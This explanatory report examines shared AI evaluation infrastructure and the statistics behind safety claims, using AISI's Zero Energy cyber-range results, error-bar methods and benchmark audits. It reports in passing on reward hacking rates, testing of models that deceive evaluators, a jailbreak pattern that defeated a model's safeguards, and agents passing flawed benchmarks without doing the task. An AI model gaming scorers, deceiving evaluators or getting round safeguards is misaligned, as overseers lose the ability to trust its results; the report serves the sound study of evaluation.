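# Shared AI evaluation infrastructure and the accuracy of safety claims

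## What the shared infrastructure consists of and how a claim is built on it

Shared AI evaluation infrastructure is the set of tests, testing software, published results and outside testers that developers, governments and researchers use when they make claims about what an AI system can do and how dangerous it is. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

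Developers use evaluation results when they decide whether to release a model and which requests it should refuse, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on measurements by his government's AI Security Institute (AISI) when he told a parliamentary committee in late 2026 that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. People increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurances of safety, but many researchers think benchmarks are too flawed for this. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise current benchmarking.

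### From test item to published sentence

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. Five links connect a claim like this to the test behind it: the items, the evaluation pipeline, the score, the interpretation and the published wording. An error in any one of them can make the claim wrong.

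Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. It is in effect a benchmark with a single item. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which belongs to a fictional research company. It has three separate domains of accounts and permissions, with single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. A model starts on a Linux machine with a network connection but no login credentials for the company's systems. It succeeds if it recovers the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the built-in administrator account in the research domain. AISI did not plant a route to that goal.

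The network differed from AISI's design because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. AISI disclosed the fault, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's description of the start as "a position of assumed compromise".

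The **evaluation pipeline** turns items into a score by prompting the model, running it, extracting and scoring its answer, and aggregating the results. When a model works for hours through many steps, the result depends heavily on the harness, the program that supplies the model's tools, memory and retries. AISI ran the Astra models with the internet off, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking disabled, and no human defenders watching the network. It also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

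**Score.** GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. AISI excluded a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short; counting it as a failure would have made the success rate 92%. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. All the runs used the same network, so they show how consistently the models solve it but provide little evidence of how often they would solve a different one.

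**Interpretation.** AISI concluded that the models can take over a simulated, hardened company network without human help or a known attack path. It also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reading is reasonable for the part of the task the models attempted, since a better harness or a larger budget might have improved their results. But the full task AISI designed includes breaking in from outside, and the runs do not establish a floor for that task because the router fault let the models skip the break-in.

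**Published sentence.** The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, which is about a third of the median. The article also gives the median, but The Jakarta Post reported only the fastest time. Mathur introduced Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended" network, though with stronger controls. AISI had used that phrase for an earlier and easier range called The Last Ones. The scores were the same throughout, and the errors came in after AISI had finished its work.

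### The four layers

AISI built the Zero Energy range itself, but most claims rest on parts that several organisations share. These parts form four layers.

The first part of the shared infrastructure is the benchmarks. Some are public, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that anyone can run. Others are wholly or largely private, which keeps their questions out of models' training data. FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, has only a few public questions. AutomationBench, the software company Zapier's test of office work across simulated business applications, has 657 unpublished tasks.

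The second layer is testing software. In May 2024, AISI released *Inspect*, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* describes its three main components: datasets, which hold the test scenarios and target outputs; solvers, which give the scenarios to the model; and scorers, which analyse the output and produce a score. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made versions of most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. Two older projects do similar work: the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). In the name of EleutherAI's project, "harness" means the testing software as a whole, not just the program around a model.

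Result databases form the layer above the software and collect scores in one place. The research organisation Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, using Inspect, takes other results from official leaderboards or primary sources, and records the source of each figure beside it. It also combines scores from 59 benchmarks into a single capability index, which it reports for 264 models. The company Artificial Analysis also publishes an index, whose version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The knowledge-work test with the most weight in the index has 91 tasks, and a panel of three AI models from different developers grades the submissions. A score on such an index therefore depends on test items written by others and partly on grading by other models.

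The fourth layer consists of testing institutions. A third-party evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's tests. Government evaluators include AISI, a directorate of the British government's technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the US Department of Commerce. Among the nonprofits, METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive their evaluators. Developers are also part of this system, since they run many of the same benchmarks and publish their own scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

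### What kind of claim a score can support

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluators test into three kinds, each needing a different set-up.

A capability claim is about what a system can do at its best. It requires strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out that performance with whatever harness, tools and budget a capable user would have. A comparison claim ranks systems, so the tasks, scoring and budget have to be the same for all of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes a comparison claim, reporting that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the security firm's own 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Tailoring a harness to one model helps show what that model can do, but it can make a comparison unfair. A standard harness that lacks a feature a model needs can make that model look weaker than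 it is.

A safeguard claim is about how well protections hold up when someone attacks them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's playbook expressly leaves open how outsiders should test tendencies, meaning what a system is inclined to do when nobody has asked for it or forbidden it. Evaluators still publish claims about tendencies. For example, the security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets credit from the scorer without doing the task as intended. It found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Lastly, a risk claim concerns how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It depends on facts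 that testing the model alone can't supply, such as who has access to the model and how well the likely victims defend themselves.

The Zero Energy runs give very different support to these five kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Support from the Zero Energy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this simulated network unaided | Strong, from the starting position it actually had |
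| Comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong; none for a ranking against other developers' models |
| Safeguard | The public version of the model would refuse to carry out the attack | None, because the safeguards were off |
| Tendency | The model attacks networks of its own accord | None, because AISI gave it the attack as its goal |
| Risk | Companies will suffer successful attacks by this model | Partial: the runs show an ability, without real defenders or real attackers |

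It is easy to compare scores from different tests as if they came from the same one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the new evaluation reveals the Astra models to be far more capable at finding attack paths than Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. That may be true, but the scores cannot show how far apart the models are without a run by Mythos Preview on the same network. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April on The Last Ones, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only three models on Zero Energy, all of them OpenAI's.

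The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence against hacking, was more careful about the last row. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reported that he still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. That second judgement is a risk claim based on both AISI's scores and the NCSC's knowledge of the state of British networks.

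The refusal rate of 91.5% supports the statement that GPT-6 Astra resists these attacks better than its predecessor, which is roughly how OpenAI words it in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. It does not show that the protection is sufficient, because attackers can try again. If, as a simplification, each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 8.5%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. At the older model's rate, it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, which might stop an attacker before the tenth try. But a skilled attacker might also succeed more often than the attacks in the test set did. When AISI tested the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness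 to apply it, as OpenAI acknowledges.

### Why sharing might raise or lower accuracy

If two laboratories test two models with different prompts, tools and budgets, a gap between the scores may come from the models or from the set-up. A shared set-up largely removes the second explanation. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* quotes Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI when it released Inspect, as saying that successful collaboration on safety testing needs "a shared, accessible approach". Keeping results comparable takes continuing work. METR had to retest models after it enlarged its set of tasks and moved from a framework called Vivaria to Inspect.

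Sharing a test also lets outsiders check it. For most of the benchmarks it runs, Epoch AI publishes the task definitions and a log of each exchange with the model, including how the software scored the answer. Outsiders can use these to find answers that the software scored wrongly. Correcting a fault in a shared benchmark fixes it for everyone who uses the benchmark afterwards.

Errors spread in the same way. A wrong answer key in a popular benchmark affects every score reported on it and every index that includes those scores. Correcting the benchmark does not automatically remove the earlier scores. Epoch AI, for example, lists both the old and the new versions of FrontierMath among the inputs to its capability index. Shared software creates a less visible dependence. AISI, Epoch AI and METR all use Inspect, so a bug in it could cause the same error in all three organisations' results.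 A reader who sees them agree about a model may still count three independent confirmations.

Developers also have a reason to train towards a test that everybody cites, and its items may end up in training data unintentionally. Epoch AI warns that developers have trained many models on material that may overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the consultancy noze, also gives a score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The older vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

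The usual remedy is to keep test items private. In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, and it says it added private test sets partly to prevent gaming. Keeping items private also limits outside scrutiny. Outsiders can read the models' work on ten public questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath logs, but they have to rely on Epoch AI's own checks for the rest.

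## How the accuracy of a claim is measured

A published score can differ from the true value because of chance error or bias. Chance error varies from one test to the next and shrinks as the number of items grows. Bias shifts every result in the same direction, and a larger test does not remove it.

Suppose a model answers 85% of items correctly, but the scoring software fails to recognise 3% of its correct answers. The reported score will be about 2.5 points too low on average, and this shortfall is called bias. On a test of 198 items, the typical chance error is also about 2.5 points. Using ten times as many items would reduce the chance error to 0.8 points but leave the bias unchanged. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the square of the typical chance error).

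Reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The faulty software would barely affect reliability, because it would lower the score by roughly the same amount each time. A test without scoring faults can still lack validity for the claim people base on it. For example, a model may get nearly the same score every time on a multiple-choice science test, but that score is weak evidence of whether the model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen. Error bars cover only chance error, so a narrow error bar doesn't rule out bias or a bad interpretation.

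### The error in a single score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, derives it by treating a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have written. If Var(s) is the variance of the item scores and n is the number of items, then

SE = √( Var(s) / n )

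When every item is simply right or wrong and the model gets a proportion p of them right, this becomes

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

GPQA Diamond has 198 items. For a model that scores 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.0254, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 80% to 90%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh items of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true average.

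A model's score depends partly on chance, because the chosen items may happen to suit the model and because its answers can change from one attempt to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Averaging repeated runs on the same items reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example from Miller, the model's probability of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking each item twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times halves it, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. An evaluator who reports only the spread between runs leaves out data noise and so understates the error in a claim about general ability.

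For some claims, the spread between runs is enough. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the specific items in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar items). Using results from 22 models, NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. Results can therefore give good support to the claim that one model did better on GPQA Diamond without showing that it is better at hard science questions.

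The usual interval also assumes a fairly large test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at a score of 0% or 100%, because p(1 − p) is zero and the error bar has zero width. It would give AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy no uncertainty. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 76% to 100%.

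The standard formula for the margin of error can make a model look safer than the test results justify. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 test prompts, the formula puts its failure rate at zero, with a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval for the same result extends up to 3.7%. At that rate, a model would give 37,000 harmful answers for every million such prompts it received.

A different correction is necessary when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they tell an evaluator less than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller's formula for this is

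SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points, so evaluators can't assume a standard adjustment and have to calculate it for each benchmark.

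### Comparing two models

When evaluators test two models independently, on different samples of items, the errors of both scores enter the comparison:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

For two models that score around 85% on tests the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.6 points. The gap must be about 7 points (1.96 × 3.6) to be significant at the 95% level, so a lead of 88% to 85% could easily be luck.

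In practice both models usually answer the same 198 items, and this helps a great deal. An unusually hard item lowers both scores and largely drops out of the difference between them. If r is the correlation between the two models' item scores, the paired standard error is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) )

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports values of r between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. These values affect the GPQA example as follows:

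| Two models near 85%, 198 items | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gap significant at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Tested independently | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Paired, r = 0.3 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Paired, r = 0.5 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Paired, r = 0.7 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, one model would be right and the other wrong on about 25 of the 198 items, and only those items provide evidence about which model is better.

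Wang, who works at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the difference is usually about the same as one model's own standard error. For GPQA Diamond, this rule of thumb again gives a threshold of 5 points. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the rule may fail for other tests, such as those of a model's willingness to deceive. Averaging repeated answers lowers the threshold further. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with averaging.

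An exact paired calculation requires both models' results on every item, so a reader who has only two percentages from two press releases cannot do it. A shared benchmark with published logs directly improves accuracy because it lets anyone replace the 7-point threshold with a smaller one without extra testing.

Passing the 95% threshold guards against mistaking luck for a real difference, but it doesn't ensure that a test will find a difference that exists. If the true gap between two models is exactly 5 points and r is 0.5, a GPQA comparison will miss it about half the time. To find a gap 80% of the time, it has to be 2.8 standard errors wide, or about 7 points even with pairing. Turned round, the same reasoning gives the number of items a test needs:

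n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one item. Miller's example asks for a 3-point gap and arrives at 969 items. It contains a slip, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference and Miller reduces it by only a third. The corrected figure is about 730, which is still more than three times the size of GPQA Diamond.

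*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of work on evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### The detection floor when a model is the judge

Open-ended tests often have no answer key, so a language model grades the responses. This judge adds an error that Miller's formulas leave out. Anand tries to measure that error in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a single-author preprint from September 2026. Nine judge models scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The test items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are benchmarks of open-ended requests, and from a set Anand built for the study.

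The result is a detection floor, the smallest difference between two systems that the test can distinguish from chance. For a single run it is

floor = 1.96 × √( 2 × ( I/nᵢ + J/nⱼ + E/(nᵢnⱼ) ) )

Here nᵢ is the number of items and nⱼ is the number of judges. I is the variance from systems doing better on some items than on others, J is the variance from judges favouring particular systems, and E is the remaining variance. The number of items does not appear under J, so if a benchmark's only judge favours one system's style, adding another judge will reduce the resulting error but adding items won't.

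For MT-Bench with one judge, Anand puts the floor at 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 points with all 80. The lower figure equals almost one point on MT-Bench's own scale of 1 to 10.

Anand then compared this with what researchers publish. A language model coded 312 papers from a pool of 628, and 227 of those 312 reported using a model judge to compare systems. Of these 227, 91.2% named the judge and 70.0% gave the number of items, but only 45.8% reported any uncertainty and 19.8% stated whether the evaluation was repeated. (A table caption in the preprint gives the number of papers as 92, but the percentages fit only 227.) A human who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 88% of the time.

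Anand was able to convert 60 of the improvements claimed in these papers to the 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points. Seventeen of them were on MT-Bench, the only benchmark with enough claims to compare with its own floor, and their median was 0.17 points. None of the 17 exceeded the floor, whether Anand calculated it for 30 items, 80 items, or the number the paper reported using.

A gain below the floor may still be real, but one judge and one run could not have confirmed it. The floor may also be too high for some of these papers, because Anand estimated it from a varied collection of systems. When a paper compares two versions of the same model, a judge will probably favour or dislike both to a similar degree, which would make J smaller. The panel also included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one, which may have raised the floor. On matched material, replacing Anand's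 generic scoring instructions with MT-Bench's own lowered the floor at 30 items only from 0.61 to 0.56, which is still more than three times the median claimed gain. The published scores alone are therefore poor evidence for the 17 improvements, but this does not show that the improvements are false.

When Anand instead asked judges which of two answers was better, their tendency to favour particular systems almost disappeared as a source of error. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Averaging over more items does not remove this bias, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders. Even with balanced orders, 37 of 53 published win-rate improvements fell below the floor for this kind of test, though, as before, Anand measured the floor on different items and judges.

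### Rankings and agreement between laboratories

A claim that one model ranks above another can be right even when both scores are wrong. To compare two rankings of the same n models, researchers use a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's version counts pairs of models:

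τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If two benchmarks rank five models identically except that the top two change places, Spearman's ρ is 0.9 and Kendall's τ is 0.8.

Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on others. But adding ten points to every score would leave these correlations unchanged, so they can't be used to check a claim that a model is below a danger threshold. They also depend on how much the models differ in ability. A weak model is easy to rank below a strong one, but a single judge would misorder neighbours in the true top ten of Anand's systems 45% to 49% of the time.

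Kendall's τ also shows how reliability can improve faster than validity. Anand used machine-written summaries that human experts had already graded. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient, which measures consistency and has a maximum of 1, from 0.71 to 0.96. The τ between the judges' ranking and the experts' rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Checking whether laboratories agree requires comparing their scores directly. If two laboratories run the same model on the same items, any difference in their scores must come from variation in the model's answers or from differences in the laboratories' set-ups. Suppose half of the variance in the GPQA example is prediction noise. Single runs in two laboratories could then differ by up to 5 points by chance. If each laboratory averages ten runs, this limit falls to about 1.6 points, and a larger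 gap suggests that their prompts, harnesses or scoring differ.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government AI institutes, has drawn up shared practices for automated evaluations. These cover protocol design, elicitation, evaluation code, running the tests and debugging. Laboratories that follow them should have more similar set-ups, but only parallel runs can establish how closely their results agree.

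### Probabilities and safety thresholds

Some claims are about what will happen, and the best form for them is a probability. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures the accuracy of N such forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

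Calibration alone doesn't make an evaluator useful. Imagine 100 model releases, of which 10 later lead to a serious incident. An evaluator who gives every release a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, but offers no help in deciding which releases to hold back. Another evaluator gives 80% to ten releases, eight of which lead to incidents, and 2% to the other ninety, two of which do. This evaluator is also well calibrated, and gets a better score of 0.036. Only claims that state a probability can be given a Brier score, so the NCSC official's view that the newest models could possibly, and perhaps likely, break into some British organisations can't be scored this way.

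Safety policies often require a developer to add protections when a model's score reaches a threshold. False reassurance means treating a model as below the threshold when it is really above it, and a false alarm is the reverse. For example, a policy might require protections for any model able to solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and use a test with 30 of them. A model with a true success rate of 55% has a 23% chance of solving fewer than 15, which would be false reassurance. A model with a true rate of 45% has a 36% chance of solving 15 or more, which would be a false alarm.

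The developer could instead set the threshold for acting at 11 solved tasks. False reassurance for the more capable model then drops to about 1%, but the weaker model triggers a false alarm 86% of the time. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with an unnecessary restriction, which can't be settled with statistics. A bigger test lowers both error rates. With 300 tasks and a threshold of 150, the false reassurance rate is roughly 4% and the false alarm rate is roughly 5%.

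Small tests can give false reassurance when a developer reports that a new model is "not significantly" more dangerous than the last one. On 30 tasks, even a large increase in danger may not be statistically significant. The claim means little unless the developer also reports how large an increase the test could have detected.

### What could show that sharing improves accuracy

These measures can show how accurate a claim is. Finding out whether shared infrastructure made it more accurate requires a comparison with claims made without that infrastructure. Four kinds of evidence would help.

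Researchers can compare a developer's self-reported score with an outsider's score for the same model and benchmark, as Epoch AI has done for eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond. This comparison shows whether developers' figures hold up, but not whether shared evaluation infrastructure is the reason. Developers may be careful with a benchmark because they know outsiders will rerun it. A similar set of scores from benchmarks that outsiders rarely check would serve as a control. In July 2026, NIST announced a US government programme that tests models on data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme may produce more outside scores.

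A before-and-after comparison checks whether errors fall after laboratories adopt common software or correct a shared benchmark. If they do, the change may be the cause. METR's retests after its move to Inspect provide some data for this, but METR added tasks at the same time, which could also have changed the results. A clean comparison would run the same models before and after a single change, and would need a trusted reference to show which result was closer to the truth.

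In a **replication**, an independent team repeats a test from its published description to see whether it gets the same result. Epoch AI's own GPQA runs are a modest example. Replication is most informative when the second team uses different software, so that bugs in the first team's software don't affect the new result. Reanalysis of existing data takes less work, and *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) demonstrates it on a recent paper. Reanalysis can show that the data do not support a conclusion, but it cannot reveal a fault in how the researchers collected the data.

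Poor reporting hinders replication. In Anand's audit, about a third of the papers did not report both the judge and the number of items. NIST wrote in its 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Differences in method also make results hard to combine. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and judged them too varied for a meaningful pooled estimate. They also found no broad safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across the leading models they examined.

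A claim's accuracy can be measured by how well it predicts later events. Evaluators would record probabilities before a release, and researchers would later score them against what happened, using the Brier score. To isolate the effect of sharing, some forecasters would see the shared test results and others would not. Serious incidents are rare, so this could take years. A correct warning may also prevent the event it predicts, which makes the forecast look wrong. AISI's Zero Energy results do not yet provide this kind of evidence because they did not include a numerical forecast of real attacks.

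An experiment could avoid several of these problems. Its organisers would give the same model to multiple laboratories and randomly assign each one to use either the shared evaluation pipeline or its own. They would then compare every result with a careful reference measurement. The reference is essential because the laboratories using the shared pipeline might agree closely with one another and all be wrong.

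## Wrong answers, broken tasks and leaked questions

A benchmark item can have a wrong answer key, a task description that omits a requirement the scorer checks, or a scorer that rejects correct work or accepts bad work. Even a sound item stops measuring ability if its answer was in the model's training data or if the model can look it up during the test. This is called contamination.

### How items go wrong

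Some benchmark makers write new questions. For *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians wrote unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguity. If the writer and the reviewers all miss a mistake in the reference answer, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

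Other makers build benchmarks from work that people did for a different purpose. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the code change that fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests, some to check the fix and others to check that everything else still works.

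The projects' programmers wrote those tests for one particular fix, so a different correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three faults, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

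Tests can also be too lenient. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a finding that AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, without a correct fix. They also found a flaw in τ-bench, a test of customer service. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The scorer accepted an empty response as a refusal, so an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

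Reference answers that software computes also contain errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Some of its reference answers used information wrongly extracted from the patient's record, and others applied the wrong rule to the right information. Some questions had no answer. The paper recommends keeping these questions and giving credit to a model that declines to answer them, since a safe medical system should pass such cases to a human.

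People who build a new benchmark from an older one usually copy its mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced reasoning errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks. A single error sometimes reappeared there in many machine-generated variants.

### What the audits found

Auditors have published counts of faulty items for several prominent benchmarks, but they chose the items they examined in different ways.

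| Benchmark | Items examined closely | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | At least 27% or 34% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | All 350, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |
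| EVMbench | A subset, from audits after August 2025 | 4 | At least 3% of 120 |

OpenAI created **SWE-bench Verified** in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not specify, and in 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task did not mention.

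The 59.4% rate covers only problems that a strong model often failed, a group in which overly strict tests are bound to be overrepresented. If the benchmark's other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%. It is probably higher, because models tend to pass problems with lenient tests, and checking only the failures misses those problems.

**SWE-Bench Pro.** In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to this harder successor. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, put it on a public dashboard intended to "ground AI safety discussions", according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June,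 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI ran a filter over the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and it flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which led OpenAI to count 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and that count was 249. Nobody reviewed the remaining 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher than either count.

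A contributor to the forum LessWrong audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*). That estimate leaves out lenient tests because they make tasks easy to pass. OpenAI's figures fall to 23% and 25% without the tasks its reviewers flagged mainly for lenient tests, so the two audits roughly agree.

OpenAI released **EVMbench** in February 2026 with the companies Paradigm and OtterSec. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The 120 flaws it uses come from 40 audits that independent researchers carried out in public contests. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) examined a subset of these flaws and concluded that four labelled as highly severe do not exist.

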